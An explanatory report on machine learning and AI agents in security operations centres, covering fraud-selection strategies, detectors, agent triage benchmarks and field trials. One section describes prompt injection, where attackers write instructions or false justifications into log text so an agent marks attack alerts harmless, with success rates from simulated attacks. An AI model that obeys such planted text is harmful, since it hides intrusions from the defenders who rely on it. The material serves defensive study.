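Checking only the top-ranked cases can also leave a model with wrong beliefs about the cases that analysts do see. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that learns which claims are fraudulent. The probability of fraud depended on two characteristics of a claim, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1:

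P(fraud) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂)).

The true weights, θ₁ and θ₂, were both 1. An insurer that always investigated the most suspicious claim chose one with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 every time. Such claims reveal only the sum of the weights, so 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as 1 and 1. After 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on the wrong values.

When the insurer instead chose claims at random, giving more suspicious claims a higher chance of selection, the estimates converged to the correct values. The researchers have not proved that this always happens, and their simulation used the correct formula for fraud, which a real team wouldn't know.

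### Setting aside part of the budget

The remedy is to investigate some cases that the model would not have chosen. Revelas and colleagues give the example of an insurer that receives ten claims a day and can investigate one. Suppose the model gives the top claim a 50 per cent chance of being fraudulent and each of the other nine a 5 per cent chance. Under the proportional rule, which picks claims at random in proportion to these chances, the insurer investigates the top claim 53 per cent of the time. The expected number of frauds found falls from 0.50 to 0.29 a day, which is a large loss in exchange for better training data.

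A SOC can limit this drawback by reserving only a few cases. Suppose it monitors 1,000 logins a day and can investigate 20. Two of the logins come from intruders who use stolen passwords and connect from the victim's own city, so the model ranks them low. If the team always investigates the top 20, it will never examine those two.

| How the team uses its 20 investigations | Chance of seeing one of the two intruders | Average wait |
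|---|---:|---:|
| Top 20 | 0% a day | Never |
| Top 18, plus 2 of the other 982 at random | 0.4% a day | About 8 months |
| Top 18, plus 2 of 40 low-ranked logins from new devices | 9.9% a day | About 10 days |

The last row assumes that both intruders use new devices. Random checks find missed attacks too slowly because attacks are so rare, so the team needs some idea of where to look. If cases 19 and 20 in the ranking each have a 5 per cent chance of being attacks, skipping them means missing one attack of a known kind every ten days on average. In return, the team discovers a new kind in about the same time. It can then search old logs for similar logins and write a rule, even if one label is too few to retrain the model.

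Random selection also lets the team estimate how many attacks it is missing. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) mentions methods that weight each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the last row, each of the 40 logins has a one in 20 chance of selection, so an attack found among them counts as 20 attacks. The weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of selection, which includes every login outside those 40 and the top 18.

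A related problem arises when software blocks suspicious activity automatically. An online shop, for example, never learns whether a blocked purchase was genuine. It can let a small control group of suspicious purchases through, preferably low-value ones, and see which turn out to be fraudulent. A SOC would take a much bigger risk by letting a suspected intruder in, so it should instead have analysts investigate a sample of what the software blocked.

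The evidence on whether exploration helps is mixed, and much of it comes from payment fraud. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) used 12 million real card transactions from 60 days, with a limit of 100 investigations a day. Using five of the 100 on random transactions, or on outliers, gave significantly worse results than always investigating the riskiest transactions.

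The researchers raised the precision of the 100 daily alerts by 5.84 per cent by adding labels that took no investigator time. Each day, they took 1,000 random transactions that nobody had investigated and labelled them all genuine. Only about 0.2 per cent of transactions were fraudulent, so about two of these labels would be wrong. The only genuine transactions investigators see are ones that look suspicious, so the extra labels gave the model examples of ordinary ones. But the method does not find missed fraud, and it trains the model to treat a little of that fraud as genuine.

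Sixty days may also be too short for exploration to show a benefit, and the measure counted only immediate success. Card companies need exploration less than SOCs do. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) explains that investigators label only a few transactions at first, but labels for the vast majority arrive later. SOCs have no comparable routine source of labels for the intrusions they miss.

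Soemers and colleagues, in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, tested a method that balances selecting likely fraud with selecting cases it could learn from. It beat commonly used offline models on real data and in a simulation, especially when simulated fraudsters changed their behaviour to avoid detection. However, the method kept learning during the test and the offline models did not, so the gain may have come partly from these updates rather than from selecting cases to learn from.

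### Google's version: synthetic labels first, analysts' labels later

A newer system avoids AI2's slow start by generating its first labels. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that Google uses on its own computers. The main example is a detector for reverse shells, commands that make a victim's machine connect to the attacker's and hand over control.

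The detector first uses deliberately loose pattern-matching rules, written with the help of a language model, to pick out every command that might be a reverse shell. A small classifier then scores these commands. After each retraining, the software sets the score threshold so that analysts get roughly the number of tickets they asked for.

A language model produces the starting data. A security analyst describes the kinds of malicious and benign commands needed, and the model expands the description into a detailed catalogue of techniques. It then writes examples for each entry and checks whether they are plausible. The model generated 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign commands in about 20 minutes.

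The researchers tested classifiers on a year of investigated tickets with carefully checked labels. A classifier trained on the 20,000 synthetic commands reached an F1 score of 0.95, and one trained on only 100 reached 0.83. An expert had spent several days collecting 70 malicious and 3,500 benign examples by hand, and a classifier trained on those scored 0.88. Each score was measured at the classifier's best threshold, which a team wouldn't know in advance.

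Google's computers produce up to 250 billion events a day, too many for a large language model to read, so the classifier examines the live events instead. It just counts short sequences of words and symbols, yet it performed as well as more complex models that try to capture a command's meaning.

Once the detector is running, the software adds analysts' verdicts to the training data and retrains the classifier every day. Each verdict's weight falls to zero over 180 days, so the most recent verdicts count most. Momeni and colleagues compared this version, after 180 days of feedback, with one trained only on the starting data, using both to classify a year's worth of distinct commands from Google's logs.

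| | Fixed model | Retrained daily |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reverse shells found | 43 | 53 |
| False alarms | 107 | 30 |
| Precision | 29% | 64% |

The retrained model found every reverse shell that the fixed one did. The test doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many reverse shells both models missed. One of the paper's example commands has "test-reverse-shell" in its name, so some of the detections may have been drills.

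The reverse-shell detector creates very little work for analysts. Its loose rules reduce 250 billion events a day to about 70,000, the classifier reduces those to five, and merging duplicates leaves an average of 0.48 tickets. Similar detectors for hacking tools and for the misuse of built-in administration tools produce 0.22 and 0.15 tickets a day. Each detector covers one narrow kind of behaviour, so a SOC would need many of them. Few tickets also mean slow feedback. At 0.48 a day, the reverse-shell classifier can learn from only about 86 verdicts over the past 180 days.

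This design helps most with the shortage of labels, because a team can train a useful detector before it has suffered an attack. It also saves analyst time. It helps less against attackers who adapt. When defenders learn of a new technique, they can quickly generate examples of it, but a technique they haven't heard of may not match the loose rules, or may match them but score too low for an analyst to see it.

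Momeni and colleagues show analysts only the highest-scoring events. They argue that real attacks are so rare that a model can always learn from another one, even if it was already confident about it. That may be true, but it doesn't help with attacks the model confidently misclassifies. Google has so few tickets that its analysts could look for some of these attacks by reviewing one extra case a day, drawn at random from the 100 commands just below the threshold. This would raise the reverse-shell workload from about 0.5 to 1.5 tickets a day.

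## How far do language models and AI agents loosen the limits?

Google's reverse-shell detector uses a language model to prepare its training data, but a small classifier examines the live events. A SOC can also use a language model on the alerts. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as the SIEM's search function, and chooses which one to use next.

Suppose an agent receives the alert about the accountant's login from Singapore. It takes roughly the same steps as a tier 1 analyst:

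1. It reads the alert, which gives the account, the address, the time and the rule that fired.
2. It searches the logs for the account's other logins and alerts, and looks up the address in a database of known malicious addresses.
3. It weighs the results and decides whether to search again. If forty colleagues log in from the same address, for example, the address probably belongs to the company's VPN.
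4. It closes or escalates the alert and writes an explanation.

A SOAR playbook can run the same searches, but only in an order an engineer chose in advance. An agent can follow up something nobody planned for, such as a new mail-forwarding rule. Some systems split the work among several agents. *CORTEX* (2025), for example, describes agents that have roles modelled on those of analysts and must base their decisions on evidence from tools.

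Agents need fewer local labels than supervised detectors because their language models were trained on manuals, program code and published intrusion reports. An agent can therefore often recognise a port scan or a password-stealing command without any labelled alerts from the SOC.

### How well do agents investigate?

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on SIABench, a two-part benchmark. One part has 25 incidents from training platforms for junior analysts, with 229 questions about what the attacker did. The agent must answer them by running forensic tools on files such as network recordings and copies of a computer's memory.

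| Model | Average share of questions answered correctly | Incidents fully solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82% | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 3 of 25 |

Fully solving an incident is hard because it takes about nine correct answers in a row, and one mistake can spoil the answers that depend on it. For instance, an agent that fails to extract a malicious file from a recording can't answer questions about it. The two best models date from 2025, and scores had risen quickly over the previous 18 months, so newer models would probably do better.

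The other part of SIABench tests whether an agent can tell real attacks from false alarms. GPT-5 recognised 52 of 55 attacks and all 80 false alarms. This task is easier than triage in a SOC because the agent was given a short recording of the relevant traffic and didn't have to work out where to look. Some of the alerts also came from CICIDS2017, the simulated dataset with the labelling errors described earlier.

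In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), agents had to search for the evidence themselves, and finding it turned out to be the harder part. The benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of logs from a simulated company through a working SIEM. The agent gets one alert and has to search for everything else. The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. On 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack, the five approaches missed between 40.4 and 70.2 per cent of the attack alerts.

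The records of the agents' searches show three causes:

- **Empty searches.** When no search returned any records, four of the five approaches closed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine, or that the logs never reached the SIEM.
- **Self-review.** Asking the agent to check its own verdict made things worse. One approach corrected 16 wrong verdicts and spoiled 79 right ones, while another corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
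- **Too little evidence before closing.** Four of the five approaches had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one, although nobody may look at a closed alert again.

The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. The second looks for weaknesses in the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. The third decides, and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. In one test, a user's account had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes, and the first agent proposed escalating because no person would log in so often. The second pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The third correctly closed the alert.

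AIDA missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts. On a sample of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system, using less than a fifth of the computation. The debate mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one. Much of the improvement over the five standard approaches seems to come from how AIDA gathers evidence. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack, which may have given it an advantage.

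The test was also easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA with no false alarms, though nobody could have known to do this without labels. All but five of the attack alerts came from scanning a website for weaknesses, and AIDA missed four of those five. It did better in a second simulated attack with more varied stages, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts.

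AIDA wrongly escalated only about 1.2 per cent of the benign alerts, but at NCSA, where one alert in 13,000 belonged to a true attack, the same rate would produce about 150 false alarms for every real alert. At 11 cents an alert, AIDA would have cost about $1.6 million to run on NCSA's 14.4 million alerts. Agents therefore still need rules or cheaper models to filter alerts first. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did as well as GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert sample, so a SOC may be able to run such a system on its own computers for less.

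### What does an agent not know about the site?

Better reasoning can't make up for facts missing from the logs. According to Tsegai and colleagues, some alerts require information about account roles, each machine's purpose, approved maintenance and planned changes. An agent could look these up if the organisation kept them somewhere searchable, but NCSA's analysts had never written down much of what they knew.

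An agent can learn some of this from analysts' past decisions. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system tested on alerts from a large company's SOC. Two of the three authors work at the Chinese technology company Baidu. A language model studies 100 past alerts of one type, with the analysts' verdicts, and writes instructions for judging such alerts. An agent applies the instructions, and the model revises them when the agent makes mistakes. The system accepts only instructions that would have caught every threat among the 100 alerts. If no instructions meet that standard, all alerts of that type go to people.

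The researchers then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type, using the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. The table's shares of benign alerts closed are derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Alert type | Threats in test | Threats caught, model alone | Threats caught, REFINE | Benign alerts closed, model alone | Benign alerts closed, REFINE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing | 66 | 98% | 100% | 11% | 34% |
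| Suspicious programs | 60 | 77% | 81% | 68% | 76% |
| Theft of password data | 19 | 83% | 100% | 51% | 47% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 5 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

The local verdicts clearly helped, but although REFINE was required to catch every threat, it missed almost one in five among later alerts about suspicious programs. The last test contained only five threats, so a perfect score there is also weak evidence. Caution created the most extra work for phishing, where analysts would still have had to read two-thirds of the benign alerts.

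REFINE needs far fewer labels than most supervised detectors, but 100 for each type of alert is still a lot for a SOC with hundreds of rules. A "threat" is any alert that the company's analysts escalated, so the system learns their mistakes along with their knowledge. The researchers repeated the work with another open model, Kimi-K2.6, and got similar results on the alerts it had learned from, but they didn't report a test on later alerts. They left out closed models because the company doesn't let its alert data leave its own systems.

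A company with a large supply of verdicts may not need a language model. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a supervised model at Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for other organisations. For each new alert, the software calculates how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, at the same customer and across all customers. If analysts closed nearly all of the similar alerts, the software closes the new one too. Analysts' latest decisions affect these rates within about five minutes, so the system can follow changes without frequent retraining.

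Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and reduced the number analysts saw by 61 per cent. Sophos estimates that AACT wrongly closed 1.36 per cent of the alerts that deserved investigation, or less than one a week per customer. This estimate is more convincing than a benchmark score because it comes from live use, but Sophos was evaluating its own system and treated its analysts' decisions as the correct answers.

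Sophos gets the estimate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, drawn from every category. The sample also provides new labels and keeps the model from learning only from its own decisions. Few organisations could copy the system, because Sophos trained it on nearly 162,000 investigated alerts from six months.

### Microsoft's trial with analysts

Benchmarks test an agent alone, but in most SOCs people work with its verdicts. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how analysts perform with a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft. The trial assigned 167 professional analysts at random to three groups and had each judge 25 real emails:

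- 52 analysts worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it judged malicious at the top.
- 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

Analysts who had the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute, assuming they skip every email the agent classifies as benign, as they normally would with the product. In the trial they judged every email, and Bono calculated the effect of the shorter queue afterwards. Only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious, so removing the benign ones leaves about an eighth of the reading. The shorter queue accounts for about 83 per cent of the gain and the agent's verdicts and explanations for the other 17 per cent, so any other filter with the same accuracy would have provided most of the benefit.

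The figure of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on those 93 emails. In Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples, the agent's precision and recall were about 80 per cent. At that accuracy the gain is 5.0 times. If a fifth of the emails are malicious, it falls to 3.1 times, which is still a large improvement.

To test how people react to the agent's mistakes, Bono gave each analyst one malicious email that the agent supposedly considered benign, with an explanation taken from a similar harmless email. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46 per cent of these attacks, while those without the agent missed 17 per cent. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict with too little checking. Because each person judged only one such email, the true difference could be between about 12 and 46 percentage points.

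The analysts were more careful with malicious verdicts. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, 54 per cent of analysts agreed, but 48 per cent of those without the agent made the same mistake. The difference is small enough to be chance. Bono concludes that people don't accept malicious verdicts without checking them, and that they don't need to review benign ones because they would mostly agree with the agent.

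The same result can instead be a reason for a SOC to keep the review and hide the verdict, if a false "benign" makes analysts miss attacks they would otherwise have caught. The trial's averages allow a rough comparison for 100 emails, 20 of them malicious, with an agent whose precision and recall are both 80 per cent.

| What analysts do | Attacks caught | Time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Read only what the agent flags | 14 of 20 | 0.9 hours |
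| Read everything, with all verdicts shown | 16 of 20 | 3.3 hours |
| Read everything, with benign verdicts hidden | 17 of 20 | 4.1 hours |
| Work without the agent | 16 of 20 | 3.8 hours |

The paper gives the times per email in seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes, as the table assumes.

Bono's approach saves nearly three hours, which a busy team could use to catch more attacks elsewhere. But it lets through two more of these 20 attacks than the team would miss without the agent. Bono reports no statistically significant loss of recall at this accuracy, after adjusting for analysts' experience. A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate loss, so it can't show that the shorter queue is equally safe.

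A SOC can get most of both benefits by having analysts check a random sample of the closed emails without telling them the agent's verdict, which is close to what Sophos does with AACT. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it supports the way Microsoft's product already works. The random assignment makes the measured effects credible, but a buyer should treat the recommendation as advice from the seller.

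### Limiting what the agent can close

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) tests a current model, Gemini 4, in a simulation of a large technology company's network, based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. In one run, detectors found 39 of 73 attacks and raised 33 false alarms a day. When Gemini 4 examined every alert, the false alarms fell to about three a day, but 12 of the 39 detected attacks were left without any alert, so analysts would never have heard of them.

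Canale then used fixed rules to limit which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a very high risk score went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the others only if its stated confidence was at least 90 per cent. Better detection rules also produced cleaner alerts. Across three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 18 to six a day.

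The model still closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack. It missed no attacks, because each had raised at least one other alert that stayed open. In three new periods, the model missed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict, so the earlier perfect result was partly luck.

The agent also did little to help with new kinds of attack, since it starts from alerts and can't investigate an attack that never raised one. The full system detected 88 per cent of attacks of the types Canale had tuned the detection rules for, but only 17 per cent of other attacks.

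Canale is the only author, and the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one would. We can therefore learn little about a working SOC from the exact figures. The comparison between an agent with full authority and one with limited authority is more useful, because both faced similar attacks.

### When attackers write the evidence

Agents also create a new weakness. Much of the text in an alert comes from the attacker, who may choose the name of a program, the wording of an email, a browser's user-agent string or the reason given in a request for access. A conventional detector converts this text into numbers, but a language model may follow instructions in it. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker adds instructions to this text, such as to mark the alert as harmless.

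In Canale's tests, plain instructions of this kind hardly ever worked. Gemini 4 followed none, and a smaller Gemini model closed one case because of them. False explanations worked better. Another language model, acting as the attacker, wrote text that made the activity look like approved work and tried again if the agent escalated. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 attacks even without such text. Of the other 24, it closed about four on the attacker's first attempt and no more in up to three further attempts. The smaller model closed about 15 of 27 within eight attempts.

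The simulated attacker tried to hide seven attacks from the full system, with its fixed limits, and hid none of them. It was told each verdict, which a real intruder usually isn't. But it was also a small model with a limited budget, and a determined criminal could practise on a private copy of the same agent.

A model told to treat log text as data rather than instructions can still be misled by a false explanation that an attacker writes into the log. The agent needs to check the explanation against something the attacker can't edit, such as the company's record of approved maintenance. If it can't look up whether the IT department planned the work, it can only judge whether the explanation sounds plausible. Missing site knowledge is therefore a security weakness as well as a cause of false alarms.

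### Letting software respond

Deceiving an agent does more damage if the agent can also take actions such as blocking an account or disconnecting a machine. Canale compared automatic containment with having a person review every alert before anyone acted.

| | Human review | Automatic containment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain them | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
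| Alerts reviewed by people each day | 76 | 6 |

The number of human reviews matches the number of alerts in the run with 73 attacks, so both counts probably cover the same attacks. If so, people contained 44 per cent of all attacks and 82 per cent of those that detectors had found, while automatic containment stopped 23 per cent of all attacks.

The automatic system was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks. The median times also cover different sets of attacks, and the 17 attacks may have been the easiest to recognise. At ten minutes each, 76 reviews would take nearly 13 hours a day, while six would take one hour. A team that can't do 76 reviews a day would not achieve the result in the left-hand column.

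Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity that resembled an attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on the action. Making an employee log in again takes a minute, while disconnecting a server that takes customers' orders could cost more than the intrusion. Canale recommends automatic action only when the software is very confident and a mistake would do little harm. A SOC could contain those cases immediately and leave the rest to people, but the simulation results don't cover that combination.

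### Adoption, trust and skills in 2026

Many security teams are cautious about AI. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reported in November that AI is fast becoming a normal part of SOCs but that trust in it is lagging.

Most of the figures come from companies that sell security products. In October, Palmer (2026) reported in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* that only 25 per cent of security teams had actively deployed AI, according to research by Flashpoint, a threat intelligence vendor. Sandle (2026) wrote in *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* that almost half of the organisations Flashpoint surveyed were using or piloting AI agents for threat intelligence, though security leaders seemed reluctant to give the agents unrestricted autonomy.

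These figures look inconsistent with each other and with Crowley's survey, in which 79 per cent of respondents used machine learning or other AI tools. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as use, which could be a pilot project, a feature in a purchased product or an agent that closes alerts.

AI may also affect how analysts learn. Swimlane, which sells security automation, surveyed 500 security workers in the United States and Britain in August and September (Kitson, 2026, *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*). *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that AI was reducing repetitive work but that some staff feared for their careers. Most respondents said the tools made their work more satisfying, including most of those who thought AI was holding back their skills, and many expected entry-level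 jobs to become harder to get (Zorz, 2026, *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*). The survey measures opinions, and Swimlane benefits from good news about automation, so the worries are more persuasive than the praise.

Microsoft's trial offers a little evidence that practice improves analysts' judgment. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than others did. Bono suggests this is because junior staff spend more of their time judging reported emails. If an agent takes over that work, the SOC may have fewer people who can tell when the agent is wrong, and it will collect fewer human verdicts for training its models. The SOC could give junior analysts some alerts every day without showing them the agent's verdict, though this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

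## In which security tasks does machine learning deliver, and how good is the evidence?

Machine learning has helped security most in tasks where labels are plentiful and somebody notices the attacks that a detector misses. Spam filtering meets both conditions, detecting intruders inside a network usually meets neither, and other common tasks fall in between.

| Task | Where labels come from | How many | What attackers can change | Cost of a false alarm |
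|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Users who mark messages as spam | Very many, every day | Wording, links and addresses, at almost no cost | A genuine email lands in the spam folder |
| Malware classification | Antivirus verdicts and expert checks | Millions of files, some labelled weeks late | The file, cheaply; what the program does, less easily | A harmless program stops working, perhaps on many machines |
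| Reported phishing | Analysts who judge emails that employees report | Few at one company, many at a large provider | Wording, page design and addresses, cheaply | A few minutes of reading |
| Account fraud | Customers who dispute payments, and investigators | Hundreds or more at a large online business | Timing and addresses, cheaply; fresh accounts and cards cost money | A lost sale and an annoyed customer |
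| Alert filtering | Analysts' past verdicts | Nearly 162,000 in six months at Sophos, far fewer at most SOCs | Which alerts the attack raises, within limits | Often ten minutes or more of an analyst's time |
| Finding intruders | Completed investigations | 11 attacks in four years at NCSA | Tools, addresses and timing, cheaply; the goal, hardly at all | Ten minutes to several hours, or a locked-out employee |

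Labels for spam filters take almost no effort to collect, because a person who finds spam in the inbox can report it with one click. Each report gives the filter a new example and shows its operator what got through. Attackers change spam constantly. By 2018, nearly all the malicious attachments that Gmail blocked on any given day differed from those of the day before. But most were variations on recent attacks, which a regularly retrained model can recognise.

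Even these labels contain mistakes. Many people report newsletters as spam because they have lost interest in something they signed up for. In 2015 Gmail made it easier to unsubscribe or block a sender, so that people had less reason to use the spam button this way. Other kinds of online abuse are harder to label. A reader often can't tell a fake product review from a sincere one, so a company with millions of reviews may still have few reliable labels.

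Missed malware also tends to come to light, because a file can be scanned again months later with better tools. Sven Krasser of CrowdStrike showed the National Academies workshop a chart of one model's daily detection rate on new malware. Over several months, the rate ranged from the high nineties to nearly 100 per cent, with no visible decline. The Android detectors described earlier did much worse, but they were tested over years rather than months and had far less data than CrowdStrike collects. The chart came from a vendor, and a detection rate alone doesn't show how many harmless files the model flagged.

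In account fraud, victims notice missing money, and the business can put a price on both kinds of mistake. Suppose a shop loses $200 on a fraudulent purchase and $5 in profit when it refuses a genuine one. If *p* is the probability of fraud, refusing is worthwhile when

200 × *p* > 5 × (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 2.4 per cent. A SOC can rarely set a threshold this way, because it doesn't know what an intrusion would cost or how likely one is.

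Reported phishing also suits machine learning, because much of the evidence is in the email itself. A model therefore needs less knowledge of the organisation than it would to judge a suspicious login. The Microsoft trial described earlier showed that an agent can save analysts a lot of time on this task. However, an agent that checks only reported emails can't catch those that fool every recipient, because nobody reports them.

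How well alert filtering works depends heavily on the SOC, since few have as many past verdicts as Sophos. Intruder detection is the hardest task because labels are scarce, attackers adapt and analyst time is limited, all at once. A missed intruder also prompts no complaint that could reveal the mistake.

### Is supervised learning any use against intruders?

At the National Academies workshop in 2019, Alex Kantchelian argued that supervised learning was not particularly useful for corporate security. Analysts had already written sophisticated rules for many known kinds of attack, and successful attacks on corporate networks were too few to train a model that could improve on those rules. Even a well-trained model was less likely to recognise an attack unlike any in its training data.

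Kantchelian was equally unenthusiastic about ordinary anomaly detection, which had a reputation for producing alerts that were irrelevant, trivial or hard to investigate. Google's document-access detector used a supervised method with invented examples to get around the shortage of attacks, so the argument was mainly against training on past intrusions.

Since then, the shortage of training labels has eased in three ways. Large vendors have collected analysts' verdicts from many customers, as Microsoft did for the million incidents in GUIDE. Language models can write examples of an attack before a company has suffered one, which is how Google trained its reverse-shell detector. AI agents can investigate many alerts using general knowledge instead of local training examples.

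None of these gives an organisation more real intrusions to test a detector on. Analysts' verdicts cover only activity that raised an alert, and language models generate examples only of techniques that someone has thought to request. Kantchelian's objection is now weaker for alert triage and for narrow, well-understood techniques, but it still holds for a general detector meant to recognise any intruder.

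Rules also still catch many of the intrusions. The classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on a commercial product's alerts caught few intrusions that the product had missed. A new model should be judged by how many attacks it catches that existing rules miss, since most of its detections may be attacks the SOC would have caught anyway.

### How many methods have researchers tested in a working SOC?

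In their survey of alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues graded the 87 core studies by the setting in which each method was tested. Only nine used real SOC data or a system in operation.

| Type of screening | Real SOC data or use | Public benchmark or detailed simulation | Limited or synthetic data | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtering | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Prioritisation | 2 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
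| Correlation | 0 | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Generative models | 2 | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 9 | 65 | 13 | 87 |

Correlation has the most studies but no field tests. Nine of the 11 correlation studies that the survey describes in detail relied on one family of datasets from DARPA, the American military research agency. Those datasets mainly record activity on Linux machines, so they provide little evidence of how well correlation works on the Windows laptops and cloud services that many SOCs monitor.

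Even the nine studies vary in the strength of their evidence. The study of NCSA's alerts measured the problem but didn't test a solution. Two others are vendor evidence or unreviewed preprints. The remaining six are in the survey's top category, for peer-reviewed tests in which analysts took part. Four of those six share authors with the survey, and a fifth, DeepCASE, was tested without analysts using it.

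Ndichu's survey includes some of the team's own studies, and co-authors who had worked on none of them graded those. Excluding these studies reduces the number with field evidence from nine to five but doesn't change the survey's conclusion. The count leaves out Sophos's AACT, one of the better field tests, because the team added it only after closing the main search.

The field results are encouraging but narrow. According to Ndichu and colleagues, a screening system that Ban and colleagues described in 2021 caught 99.598 per cent of highly critical alerts at one organisation, with a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent. The 99.598 per cent figure may be less precise than it looks. If it is a simple proportion, it could come from a test with as few as 249 critical alerts, of which the system missed one. In that case, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 97.8 to 99.99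 per cent, and it would be wider if many of the alerts came from the same few attacks.

A larger test would narrow the interval, but it would still cover only one organisation. The features the model used are not public, so other teams can't easily repeat the test. A later system by the same group cut false positives by 53 per cent on company logs, but the researchers did not track its performance over time.

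Microsoft ran a trial of its Security Copilot assistant with 149 novice analysts. Those with the assistant worked 25.9 per cent faster and were 7 per cent more accurate than those without it. Participants knew whether they had the assistant, and Microsoft was testing its own product. The result is useful evidence about beginners, but experienced analysts may gain less.

Only one of the 87 studies tested whether a method worked in more than one environment, and it combined a company's data with a public benchmark. This is a serious gap because the meaning of an alert depends so much on the site. Ndichu and colleagues also found very few negative results. Researchers probably try many methods that don't work and never publish the results, so the average published result is likely to be better than what a SOC would get.

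These grades apply only to alert screening. They describe where a test took place, not how well the researchers designed it. A carefully designed simulation can answer a narrow question better than a poorly measured deployment, but it can't show that analysts will use a system or that it will still work next year.

### Common errors in published research

Laboratory results are harder to trust because researchers often make known mistakes. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten such mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third settled disputes. Every paper contained at least three of the mistakes, fully or in part.

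- **Sampling bias**, in 90 per cent of papers: the data did not represent the real problem well.
- **Data snooping**, in 73 per cent: the model learned from information that would not have been available in practice, such as samples from the future.
- **Unsuitable measures, laboratory-only tests and weak assumptions about attackers**, each in more than half.

The papers discussed only 22 per cent of these problems. Arp and colleagues also asked the papers' authors for their views, and 49 replied, covering 13 of the papers. All agreed that their paper might have at least one of the problems, and they named 2.8 on average. The reviewers were therefore stricter than the authors, but not drastically.

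An experiment with Android malware shows how much such a mistake can matter. Researchers often take apps from a large public collection, in which most apps come from Google's store. But among the apps that at least ten antivirus products have flagged, about 70 per cent come from Chinese app stores. A detector trained on this mixture can do well by learning which store an app came from.

Arp and colleagues trained the Drebin detector twice on 10,000 benign apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps, taking the malicious apps from Chinese stores the first time and from Google's store the second.

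| Source of the malware | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese app stores | 99.4% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Google's store | 98.0% | 93.0% | 84.6% |

When all the apps came from one store, the share of malware the detector missed rose from 3.6 to 15.4 per cent, though overall accuracy barely changed. In the first test, one of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as benign was the web address of Google's store, which has nothing to do with whether an app is harmful. The second test was still too easy because it did not account for the apps' dates.

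Only four of the 30 papers dealt with network intrusion, and some covered subjects far from a SOC's work, such as identifying a program's author. The researchers chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to other security research, but the number of problems is striking because the field's most selective conferences accepted these papers.

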